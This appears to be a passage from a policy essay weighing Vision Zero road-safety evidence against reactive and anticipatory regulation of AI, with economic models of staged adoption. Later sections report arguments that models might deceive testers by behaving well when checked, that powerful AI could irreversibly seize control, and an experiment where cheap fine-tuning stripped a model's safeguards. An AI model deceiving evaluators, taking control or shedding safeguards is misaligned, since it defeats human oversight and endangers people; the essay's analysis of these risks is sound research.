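Norway has not applied the Safe System fully, so its record may understate what the design method can do. Elvik (2023), in *What would a road safety policy fully consistent with safe system principles*, estimated that full compliance in speed limits, road design, maintenance, vehicle safety and obedience to traffic law would cut Norwegian deaths by 50 to 70 percent. That would have reduced the 111 deaths of 2025 to between 33 and 56.

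Elvik calls the estimate conservative, but it describes a hypothetical country, and part of the gain depends on road users obeying the law perfectly, which better roads alone cannot ensure. Still, it implies that Norway could more than halve its road deaths by following principles it has already accepted, and that the obstacle is putting them into practice.

### Recent setbacks

Sweden is well behind its own schedule. Its interim target allows at most 133 deaths in 2030, and 213 people died in 2024. The 203 deaths of 2025 were a small improvement, but 204 people had died in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. To reach 133 by 2030, deaths would have to fall by about 8 percent every year:

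(133 / 203)^(1/5) ≈ 0.92

Between 2024 and 2025 they fell by 5 percent. Drivers are also obeying speed limits more often. The share of traffic on national roads that keeps to the limit rose from 49 percent in 2020 to 54 percent in 2024. At that pace it would reach a little over 60 percent in 2030, far below the 80 percent that Sweden needs.

Serious injuries are a bigger problem if Vision Zero is judged by its own goal. In 2024, about 4,600 people suffered injuries likely to leave lasting impairment, and the ceiling for 2030 is 2,800. ETSC reports that recorded serious injuries in Sweden rose by 33 percent between 2015 and 2025. Injuries to cyclists have risen sharply since 2021. Trafikverket thinks a new law on reporting probably accounts for some of this, and electric scooters have also become more common. Police figures, which cover far fewer injuries, fell slightly in 2025. The true trend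 is therefore uncertain, but there is no sign that serious injuries have fallen nearly as much as deaths.

These totals also leave out pedestrians who fall with no vehicle involved. Such falls are the most common cause of serious injury in Swedish traffic areas, and Sweden has a separate target for them.

Norway had 110 road deaths in 2023, 87 in 2024 and 111 in 2025. If deaths happen independently at a steady average rate, a yearly count of around 100 will typically vary by about 10 in either direction by chance, since the standard deviation is the square root of the average. The low figure for 2024 was probably partly good luck, and much of the rise in 2025 is regression to the mean.

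If 2026 also ended badly, it would be harder to blame chance. *En av de verste ulykkessomrene på ti år* (Statens vegvesen, the Norwegian road authority, 2026) described one of the worst summers for accidents in ten years. *Flere dør i trafikken* (Rizvi, 2026) cited official figures showing that 98 people had died by the end of October. At that rate, the year's total would be about 118.

One-year changes in road deaths are very weak evidence of a safety regime's merits. NHTSA estimates that American deaths fell by 6.7 percent in 2025, slightly more than in Sweden, but the United States was coming down from a pandemic-era peak of 43,230 deaths in 2021, which was higher than its total in 1997.

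### American cities that made the pledge

Since 2012, dozens of American cities have promised to eliminate road deaths, usually within 5 to 15 years. Many have rebuilt little of their street network, so their record is a rough test of adopting the goal without the design method. Washington, D.C. aimed for zero deaths by 2024, but 47 people died on its roads that year. NHTSA estimates that the number fell to 25 in 2025.

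Ferenchak's *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (2023) used national data from 2007 to 2019 to compare the yearly number of fatal crashes before and after 18 cities made the Vision Zero pledge, which they did between 2012 and 2016. The number fell by a statistically significant amount only in New York and Chicago. It rose in 15 of the 18 cities, and in five of those the increase was significant. Adjusting for population growth changed these results little.

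The count of 2 successes in 18 cities makes the result look slightly worse than it is. In a city with 25 fatal crashes a year, that number will vary by about 5 through chance, so a test covering only a few years could miss a real improvement of 10 percent. But small samples don't explain why most of the cities got worse. Even the two successes were incomplete, since Chicago's rate had been rising for four years by the end of the study and New York's rose in 2019.

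Ferenchak also looked for a delayed effect. In seven cities the death rate rose after the pledge and then began to fall in 2017 or 2018, usually by more than the national rate did. This may mean that the cities' work was starting to reduce deaths. But the pattern was statistically significant in only four of the seven cities, and the national trend was turning downward at about the same time.

A comparison with cities that made no pledge is more favorable. Between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, yearly deaths per 100,000 people in the 100 largest American cities rose by 33 percent, from 6.97 to 9.28. In the rest of the country they rose by only 5 percent, from 12.03 to 12.59. Most of those large cities had not made an early pledge, so the contrast mainly shows that urban streets became more dangerous in general. The difference between the early adopters and the others is more relevant:

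| Group of cities | Deaths per 100,000, 2008–2012 | Deaths per 100,000, 2018–2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 with an early pledge | 5.07 | 5.85 | +15% |
| 83 without one | 8.35 | 11.71 | +40% |

The 17 cities did better, but they were also denser and often richer from the start. A model that adjusts for density, income and the number of car commuters estimates that deaths per 100,000 people rose by 1.99 in the pledge cities and by 3.21 in the others. If the pledge made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine, so the evidence for a benefit is only suggestive. Results also varied widely between cities. New York's rate fell by 23.5 percent, while Portland's rose by 69 percent and San Jose's by 61 percent. The rate in Henderson, Nevada, which had made no early pledge, fell by 41 percent.

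Supporters of Vision Zero reply that a pledge was never supposed to save lives by itself, and that the cities that invested in safer streets did better. Some evidence supports this. In Ferenchak's data, results were better in cities where more people walked or used public transit, and in cities whose plans gave more attention to pedestrians, cyclists and technology. Cities that wrote more about enforcement in their plans did worse on pedestrian deaths. Earlier research in New York had linked lower vehicle speeds to fewer collisions and injuries on individual streets.

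However, Ferenchak measured a city's priorities by counting words in its action plan, and a city can write often about pedestrians without building crossings for them. The analysis also tested many words against several kinds of death in only 18 cities, so some of the links may be coincidences. Density and transit use mostly result from decisions made long before the pledge. They help explain why New York did better than San Antonio, but they aren't evidence that New York's Vision Zero spending worked.

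Safety staff in 14 large cities gave similar explanations to interviewers in 2025. In the seven cities with low death rates, they described political support, larger budgets and growing teams. One city had two transportation planners in 2008 and later had about 25. Staff in the seven cities with high rates more often described wide, fast roads, little money and weak enforcement. In one of these, an official felt the city had adopted Vision Zero without giving it many resources. These accounts are plausible, but the interviewers had chosen the cities by their death rates, so everyone was explaining a result they already knew. Nobody has yet shown across many cities that each additional dollar or rebuilt street after a pledge led to fewer deaths.

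### How strong the evidence is for each part

Vision Zero's moral claim cannot be judged by death statistics, but researchers can check whether governments that accept it behave differently. The evidence from Sweden is mixed, because the road authority rebuilt many dangerous roads but speeding is still widespread.

The evidence that a goal of zero deaths saves more lives than ordinary targets is weak. Great Britain came close to matching Sweden with ordinary targets and no national zero goal, and most of the American cities that promised zero deaths saw deaths rise. The ITF considers seven countries on course to halve their road deaths by 2030. They include Poland, Lithuania and South Korea, but not Sweden or Norway. That comparison is a little unfair, because countries with more dangerous roads have more easy improvements left to make.

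The best argument for the goal is that it can make unpopular changes possible. Hardly anyone living near the first Swedish road with a cable barrier wanted it, and an agency with a more modest aim might have given up. The goal could have saved many lives this way, but they would show up in the data only as an effect of barriers. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without a zero goal and see which persisted with measures the public disliked.

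The evidence for the design method is much stronger, at least for its individual measures. Studies of barriers, roundabouts and lower speeds found large reductions in deaths, and the physics explains why. The case that the whole method lowers national death totals is moderately good. The Norwegian studies support it but don't prove it. The Netherlands has designed roads on similar principles since the 1990s, and its road deaths still rose by 22 percent between 2015 and 2025, which is a reason not to expect too much from the method. Cyclists make up a large share of Dutch road deaths, and a road that protects people in cars may do much less for someone who falls off a bicycle.

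Vision Zero has very likely saved more lives in Sweden than incremental regulation alone would have, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The cable-barrier roads alone may prevent between 77 and 100 deaths a year compared with the old design, yet Sweden has only 28 fewer deaths a year than it would at the British rate. Both figures can be roughly right, because Great Britain made its own roads safer by other means, and Sweden would probably have improved its worst roads even without Vision Zero. The British comparison suggests an advantage of tens of lives a year, and the hundreds implied by the American comparison are much harder to defend.

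## What learning from accidents requires, and when AI harms prevent it

American and Swedish officials could both learn from crashes because there were so many of them. NHTSA based its case for stability control on hundreds of fatal rollovers, and Swedish forecasters worked from detailed records of every recent fatal crash. Many AI harms could produce similar records, but others may be too rare or too destructive for anyone to learn from them in time.

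### The conditions for learning from accidents

Two simple formulas describe how long a reactive regime takes to protect people and how much harm they suffer in the meantime:

years until people are protected = n/λ + d

harm in the meantime = (n + λd) × s

Here λ is the number of accidents a year, n is how many accidents investigators need before they recognise the cause, d is the number of years from then until the safeguard is in general use, and s is the average harm per accident.

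A junction with five crashes in three years meets the American threshold for considering a stop sign. If engineers then take a year to put one up, drivers wait four years and suffer about seven crashes. If a technology fails only once every ten years and investigators again need five cases, they will wait 50 years to start on a rule.

The formulas show that a reactive regime needs frequent accidents, or the wait for evidence becomes too long. The harm from each accident must also be limited, because people have to live through every accident that happens before the safeguard arrives. Investigators must be able to trace causes, because they can act on fewer cases when the cause is clear. Swedish road crews sometimes put up a guard rail after a single death because the investigation has shown what went wrong.

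The technology must also change more slowly than the rules. Otherwise the safeguard arrives after people have moved on to another product with different faults. Finally, it must be possible to repair both the faulty products already in use and the damage they have done.

Frequent accidents provide a lot of evidence, but the evidence helps only if officials act on it, and many people can be harmed while they delay. The long delay to the air bag rule in the United States may have led to tens of thousands of deaths, even though the country had plenty of crash data throughout.

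Cars met these conditions unusually well. Most crashes hurt a few people, investigators could examine the wreck, and a car from 1985 worked much like one from 1970. Takata's airbag inflators were one exception. They deteriorated over years, so the explosions began after the company had sold millions of them, though carmakers could still recall the cars.

### Ten years without a catastrophe

Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe has not happened for ten years. If its chance in any one year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of ten quiet years is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest yearly risk that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes ten quiet years a 5 percent chance:

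(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a catastrophe had a 26 percent chance of happening each year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of ten years without one. Statisticians often use the average number of events per year instead, which gives a limit of 0.30, because e^(−10 × 0.30) ≈ 0.05. Both limits describe the same risk, but the second is slightly higher because it allows for more than one event in a year.

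Dividing three by the number of quiet years gives an approximate upper limit on the yearly risk. Showing that the risk is below 1 percent a year therefore takes about 300 quiet years, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

The risk may be far below 26 percent, and it could be zero. But someone who believes that it is very low needs a reason other than the quiet decade, such as an understanding of why the system cannot fail in that way. For road deaths, a single year gives a fairly precise estimate. With 203 deaths in a year, chance alone typically moves Sweden's total by about 14, or 7 percent.

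The record for AI is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, but the models of ten years ago could do far less than today's, so a decade without a disaster from weak models is little evidence about strong ones. And if a disaster would leave no survivors, anyone who checks the record will find no such disaster in it, however high the risk has been.

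Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. If there are 20 a year and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning into a disaster, the yearly risk is about 2 percent. Investigators can count the near misses, but they have to estimate the chance of disaster by working out how the remaining safeguards might have failed.

### How well AI harms meet the conditions

Everyday AI harms, such as bad advice and fraud, are most like car crashes. Rare and large harms, such as an attack on a power grid, meet fewer of the conditions for learning from accidents, and irreversible harms may meet none.

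| Condition | Everyday harms | Rare and large harms | Irreversible harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents are frequent | Yes, but many go unrecorded | No | No |
| Each one is bounded | Usually, unless many systems share a fault | Only in that society survives | No |
| Investigators can trace causes | Partly | Partly, with few cases to compare | Possibly not |
| Technology changes more slowly than rules | Mostly not | Mostly not | Mostly not |
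| Repair is possible | Usually | Slowly and at great cost | No |

Even everyday harms can be hard to see. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll and three colleagues, describes a model that helped American hospitals decide which patients should get extra care. The model used each patient's past health costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals spend far less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers were worried about bias but missed this source of it. A patient who was passed over could hardly have known why, so there was no obvious accident to investigate.

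Investigators may also stop too early. In 2018 an automated Uber test car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed them, and prosecutors charged the human safety driver. Kroll and colleagues point out that people are poor at supervising a machine that usually works, because their attention drifts. An inquiry that stops at the driver leaves the design unchanged. Sweden's road authority had to overcome the same habit of stopping at the driver before it could learn much from crashes.

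A small error can cause a large accident when many systems share it. In 2024 a badly formatted update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Many businesses now build products on the same few AI models, so a fault in one model could appear at once in all the products built on it. Each case might do little damage, but s in the formula would have to include the damage from all of them.

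AI does worst on the speed of rulemaking. Stability control took about 15 years to go from its first sale to every new American car, which was quick by the standards of car safety. Officials also tend to leave rules unchanged once they have written them. Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, cites a 2017 survey that found 68 percent of American federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent had been updated only once. Thierer uses this finding to argue against detailed rules made in advance, but it is also a problem for rules made after accidents, because a regime that never revises its rules can't apply what later accidents teach.

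Companies are putting AI into systems whose failure would affect many people. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming part of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

How easily a model can be repaired depends largely on who holds it. A company can correct a model on its own computers within hours, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot correct the copies other people hold. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked a model from Meta how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, and it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel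 and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon. But anyone could download a leading open model of the time, a file of about 140 gigabytes, in little more than an hour, and a better safeguard in the next version would not have changed the copies already downloaded.

Investigators can sometimes learn a lot from a single case of a rare, large harm, but one case cannot show them how often such harms will happen, and they may prepare too narrowly for a repeat of it. The main alternative is to study tests and near misses, which requires companies to look for problems before anyone is hurt.

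Some irreversible harms might not involve an accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they had permanently lost any meaningful influence over the future. They might remain alive and prosperous throughout. A regime that waits for accidents would have nothing to react to, because no single day would stand out as the disaster. Delegation alone would not cause this, because people may keep the ability to take decisions back. But they could lose that ability gradually, before anyone treats the loss as a safety problem.

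### The argument that there may be no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument against waiting for accidents in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while an existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

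Humanity learned by trial and error to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl. Bostrom argues that this cannot work for existential risks, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". People would need to foresee new kinds of threat, act decisively against them, and accept the economic costs and moral drawbacks.

When the first atomic bomb was tested, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but nobody could safely have found that out by running the test. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because decisions have to rest on what people know at the time.

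Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, applies similar reasoning to AI systems far smarter than people in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Yudkowsky argues that developers must get it right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would be able to kill everyone if misaligned. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but after that point "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors".

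Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment comes mostly from the lack of retries. He thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, researchers would probably find out which ideas work, as they have in other sciences.

A reactive regime fails in this way only if an AI failure could be impossible to recover from, not show up in trials with safer systems, and happen before rules adapt. People who reject the argument usually reject only one or two of these premises.

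### Could a society recover?

Yudkowsky thinks a system much smarter than people could overpower them in ways they would neither expect nor be able to resist. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, rejects much of this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), but he accepts that powerful AI systems could deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity. He sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control if extremely powerful misaligned systems were already running.

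Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and circumstances and some would adapt. They say an argument for extinction has to explain how the first failure spreads, why nobody stops it, and why the survivors cannot recover. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the others. For instance, evidence that an AI system is very good at finding weaknesses in software does not show that it could stop people from restoring the power supply.

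This is a good reason to distrust any quick inference from an impressive test result to the end of humanity, but it doesn't show that recovery would be possible. Nobody has observed a conflict between people and a much more capable AI system, so both sides are extrapolating.

Other critics would put more effort into recovery. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for this in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people cannot foresee most dangers, and that a society that spends heavily on preventing the ones it imagines has less left for the rest. Trial and error, by contrast, produces knowledge and wealth that people can use against almost any danger, including those nobody predicted. He accepted anticipation where a danger is likely and well understood, but preferred resilience where uncertainty is great.

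In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply a similar idea to current AI. They doubt that aligning models and restricting access to them will be enough, because they expect models to keep improving quickly and highly capable ones to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences in which resilience, today the most neglected, "must become central".

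Resilience can make some disasters expensive but recoverable when they would otherwise have been permanent. A country with working backups for its power grid can survive a failure that would otherwise have ruined it, and then learn from it. In the formula, resilience reduces s. But people have to build the backups before they need them, so resilience against large disasters also requires a good deal of anticipation.

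Wildavsky's advice is hardest to apply to loss of control over AI, the case Bostrom had in mind. Wildavsky would rely on resilience because such a loss is very uncertain, while Bostrom would try to prevent it because it may be permanent. Trial and error strengthens a society only if it survives the error, so Bostrom has the better argument wherever permanent loss is a realistic possibility. Wildavsky's argument remains strong for the much larger number of AI failures that people can survive.

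### Would earlier systems reveal the failure?

Developers test new models before releasing them, and could find a dangerous fault while the model is still too weak to do much damage. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why they might not. Developers have to train a system where its mistakes are harmless, then rely on it where mistakes can do harm. Greater intelligence also gives a system new options, so a fault may first appear when the system is already intelligent enough to be dangerous, or return after an earlier fix.

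The most troubling possibility is that a model might behave well because it has worked out that people are checking. Yudkowsky offers a rough estimate of how much this would hide. With no other information, one can guess that deception appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems in very intelligent systems, so about half of the problems would appear only after models could deceive their testers. Researchers could try to produce these problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them correctly, and find solutions that still work on the real systems.

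Christiano agrees that developers have to succeed on the first critical try but denies that they must do so with little useful evidence. Researchers can already study small models of alignment failures and test methods for understanding what happens inside a network. They can also study deception before it becomes dangerous. Solving deception would let them go on to find other hidden problems, which hardly matter if deception remains unsolved.

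Christiano also expects a more gradual path. Developers train each model to do impressive things, so training works against a model that conceals its abilities. Before any system can do something overwhelming, others will have done slightly less impressive things. Developers can also keep training and checking as capability rises, so a method that works on a weak model does not need to carry over directly to a vastly stronger one.

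However, Christiano concedes that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to. He thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not feel that pressure until it is too late. There may also be no clear alarm that convinces everyone of the danger. Evidence of the danger could therefore be available to anyone who looks for it, without the kind of public accident that prompts a new rule.

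The history of the air bag offers support for both anticipatory and reactive regimes. Early tests correctly showed that air bags save lives, but they led to estimates that were far too high and gave too little warning of the danger to children. NHTSA arrived at an accurate figure only by using data from cars on the road. If Yudkowsky's premises are right, nobody could make that correction for an AI system whose first serious failure is fatal.

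Kroll and colleagues argue that many famous disasters came from hazards that people already knew about, and they question whether ignorance is usually the problem. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in weather colder than the rockets were designed for. Because of pressure at NASA, the American space agency, and at its contractor, the launch went ahead despite the warnings. Before the fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing persuaded regulators that a new system on the plane was safe on the grounds that a similar one had worked in a military tanker. The two systems differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots.

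Silicon Valley Bank is the clearest example. Its risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. Staff responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank collapsed.

These cases suggest that preventing accidents requires someone with the power to stop the work, as well as knowledge of the hazard. Kroll and colleagues think an organisation should decide in advance which concerns will be decisive, because otherwise it will argue about each one again under pressure. But they start from disasters and look back for warnings, so their evidence cannot show how many similar warnings came to nothing. This is a weakness because a manager who stopped work for every concern would stop it very often.

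They also reject the whole debate about existential risk from AI as a distraction from how real systems fail. Yet their cases are a serious problem for anyone who hopes weaker AI systems will provide enough warning. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whom they cite, people at NASA had grown used to flaws that had caused no immediate harm, and each successful flight made the next risk look more acceptable. If AI developers respond to near misses the same way, they could fail to use the evidence even if Christiano is right that it will exist.

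### Would rules arrive in time?

Yudkowsky argues that one careful company cannot remove the time pressure. Computer chips are widespread and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expects that about two years after the first developer can build a world-destroying system, five others will too. If the leading developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless both hardware and software stopped improving everywhere.

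Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula only helps to organise the question. A widening gap may still be safe if control started with a large margin, and a constant gap may already be dangerous. Judging the risk therefore requires knowing what people can still detect and stop, as well as how quickly AI is improving.

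The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have more time. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. In slides with the same title, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and says of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track".

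More recently, Kapoor and colleagues have argued that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than the models' abilities will. They also doubt some forecasts of explosive progress, in which AI takes over AI research. AI has improved rapidly on tasks with checkable answers, but they see a growing gap between its performance on these and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is sensible because such results can go out of date within months.

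Christiano thinks that once AI has a large impact on the world, it will transform the world beyond recognition within years rather than decades, and possibly within months. If so, regulators who worked at the pace of car safety rules would act far too late.

Slow adoption protects best against harms that depend on widespread use. If hospitals take ten years to adopt a system, regulators can learn from the first few hospitals that use it. Slow adoption protects much less against a model that causes serious harm while its developer is still testing it, before anyone has adopted it. Warnings about critical infrastructure also suggest that adoption is not slow everywhere. However, only a few companies build the most capable models, so a rule for developers could take effect much faster than a car standard, which spreads only as people replace their cars.

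### The cost of acting early

Someone could accept that a permanent AI disaster is possible and still oppose strict rules in advance, because those rules can also do harm. Thierer calls the opposing view the precautionary principle, which assumes a new product is harmful until proven safe. The main objection is that such rules prevent people from learning by experiment. Companies improve their products by finding out what goes wrong, and if regulators forbid them to try, nobody learns from the results. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the inventions that were never made.

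Early rules can also address the wrong danger. In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, cites late nineteenth-century laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car. On this account, officials were applying what they knew about runaway horses. The rule removed the car's main advantage, its speed, and kept pedestrians from learning how to behave around faster traffic. AEI suspects that AI regulators are also borrowing methods from technologies they already understand.

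The officials were right that speed was dangerous. Fast cars went on to kill millions of people, many of them pedestrians, and Vision Zero's engineers eventually returned to very low speeds where cars and people mix. The officials' mistake was to apply one crude limit everywhere, when separate roads and better cars would later make higher speeds much safer.

Thierer accepts, as an exception, that the strictest controls may be right when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Autonomous weapons already meet this test, but most AI products do not. Thierer and Bostrom disagree less than their language suggests, since both would treat a possible permanent disaster differently from a faulty chatbot.

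They differ more over proof. Thierer wants critics to establish a risk by weighing costs and benefits, not just imagine it. That is fair for everyday harms, where there are cases to count. But for a disaster that has never happened, even decades of data could not settle the matter, by the calculation above. If critics had to provide such proof, the exception would almost never apply.

Arbel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They accept that AI may bring enormous benefits, but think the range of possible harms justifies oversight of the technology itself, including during research and development. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, arguing that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose likely harms include inequality (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Rules that concentrate AI in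 a few approved companies could plausibly worsen that inequality. A narrower rule, such as a duty to test for specific dangers, would do much less harm if the fear of superintelligence turned out to be wrong.

### What evidence could settle

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can check, such as whether faults in one generation of models predict faults in the next, and whether the fixes keep working. Christiano's case is stronger if both are usually true, and Yudkowsky's is stronger if serious faults keep appearing without any sign in earlier models. Researchers can also measure how quickly hospitals, banks and power companies adopt AI, and how long regulators take to respond to a known problem. Records of what companies do after a near miss would help show whether Kroll and colleagues are right about ignored hazards.

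It is much harder to test whether humanity could recover from the worst failure, because nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can study only the separate steps of a recovery, such as how quickly people could shut down a spreading AI system or restore essential services without it.

Small differences over each premise can add up to a large difference in the conclusion. Suppose that someone gives a one-in-three chance that the worst failure of a powerful AI system would be permanent. If so, they see a one-in-three chance that earlier systems would not reveal it, and if that is also true, a one-in-three chance that rules would come too late:

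1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 4 percent

Someone else who gives each premise a two in three chance gets about 30 percent. Neither person is certain of any premise, and they are not very far apart on any one, but their answers differ by a factor of eight.

Better evidence could narrow that difference, but people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Two people who both put the risk at 4 percent might still disagree about how long to delay a useful medical system to reduce it. Economists have built formal models of this tradeoff.

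## Releasing early or waiting: economic models and self-driving cars

Suppose that a new technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, releasing it causes an irreversible loss of 200. Releasing it to everyone at once is worth slightly less than nothing:

0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × 200 = −2

If people can learn the truth by waiting for one period, they lose the first period's benefit but release the technology only if it is safe:

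0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting is therefore much better, even though the technology is very probably safe. Now suppose that the loss is only 20 and that people can withdraw the technology as soon as the harm appears. Immediate release is then worth more than waiting:

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16

A third option is to release the technology at one tenth of full scale in the first period, which also reveals the truth. With the original loss of 200, the value of this pilot depends on whether the harm shrinks with the scale:

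if it does: 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 20 = 7.9

if it does not: 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 200 = −10.1

A pilot worth 7.9 is still slightly worse than waiting, because waiting here provides the same information without the risk of loss. But if people can learn about a technology only by using it, the pilot is the best choice. A pilot that can cause the full loss is the worst choice, because it carries the same danger as full release for a tenth of the first-period benefit.

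Economists who have modelled AI regulation reach different conclusions largely because they assume different things about where the information comes from and whether people can undo the harm.

### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that information arrives with time. In their model, a new technology speeds up economic growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. Their example starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, in which case it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t quiet years, the odds are:

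odds of a disaster = 0.25 × e^(−0.05t)

The probability is about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt first and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that the damage it could do grows along with its abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. The result holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces; otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The 40 and 60 years are illustrative because nobody knows the true values of the inputs.

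In this model, unregulated companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Industries might also adopt it in the wrong order. For instance, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that badly harms a democracy. A single tax on all industries would slow adoption but not correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous uses until a set date.

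Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that people discover harms only by using AI. The more they use it, the more likely a hidden harm is to show up. Suppose that using AI is worth 10 per period, that the harm costs 50 per period if it exists, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would pay only if the chance of harm were below 20 percent. With learning, and if people can stop using AI once they find harm, full adoption is worth:

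10 − 50μ + 0.9 × 10 × (1 − μ)

The sum is positive as long as μ, the chance of harm, is below about 32 percent, so it can be right to accept an expected loss at first in order to learn. (The formula in Gans's draft gives a higher threshold, but it does not follow from the payoffs.) People should be more careful if they cannot reverse adoption. With the same payoffs and a 20 percent chance of harm, it is better to start at half scale.

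The two assumptions suit different harms. A laboratory test can show that a model gives dangerous advice about chemicals, but AI's effect on pupils' learning becomes clear only when real schools use it. Gans's argument is also harder to apply to schools, because they may be unable to stop using AI after finding that it does harm.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, look for a compromise in limited test releases. In their model, the chance that a test produces useful information depends on the number of users:

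chance of learning = (users / users needed for certainty)^α

The exponent α is below 1, so the first users add the most to a test's chance of producing the information. If α is 0.5 and certainty requires a million users, a test on 10,000 people has a 10 percent chance of producing it, and a test on 250,000 has a 50 percent chance. The regulator decides whether a product needs a test and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it.

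Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this to a tax because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. A developer who is sure that a product is harmless expects to pay almost nothing under a tax on actual harm, so the tax has little effect. The regulator cannot adjust the rate to compensate, because it does not know what the developer believes. Their example of a voluntary test release is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model. But in their model the harm to others is proportional to the number of users, as in the pilot worth 7.9.

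### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and as time passes. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up, and it cannot scale back down. It may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because other people bear some of the harm or because it would collect an unusually large share of the gains.

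Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit". In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows so far, and makes that the maximum. The company may go more slowly and pays no tax below the limit. The regulator then sets the next limit using any new evidence. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommended a simpler rule, a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments.

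Their first theorem shows that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the company privately knows and however much it likes risk. The simple part of the proof is that if the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than to steer the technology directly. The harder part shows that a better-informed company never leaves society worse off, on average, than direct steering would.

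Suppose, for example, that the next expansion is worth 10 if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, the expansion costs society 200, of which the company bears 50. The expansion is then worthwhile for society if the chance of danger is below about 5 percent (10/210), and for the company if it is below about 17 percent (10/60). The regulator thinks the chance is 2 percent and allows the expansion. If the company has private evidence that puts the chance at 30 percent, it will hold back, and society benefits. If the evidence puts the chance at 10 percent, the company will go ahead. That is bad for society, but a regulator without the evidence would have made the same decision.

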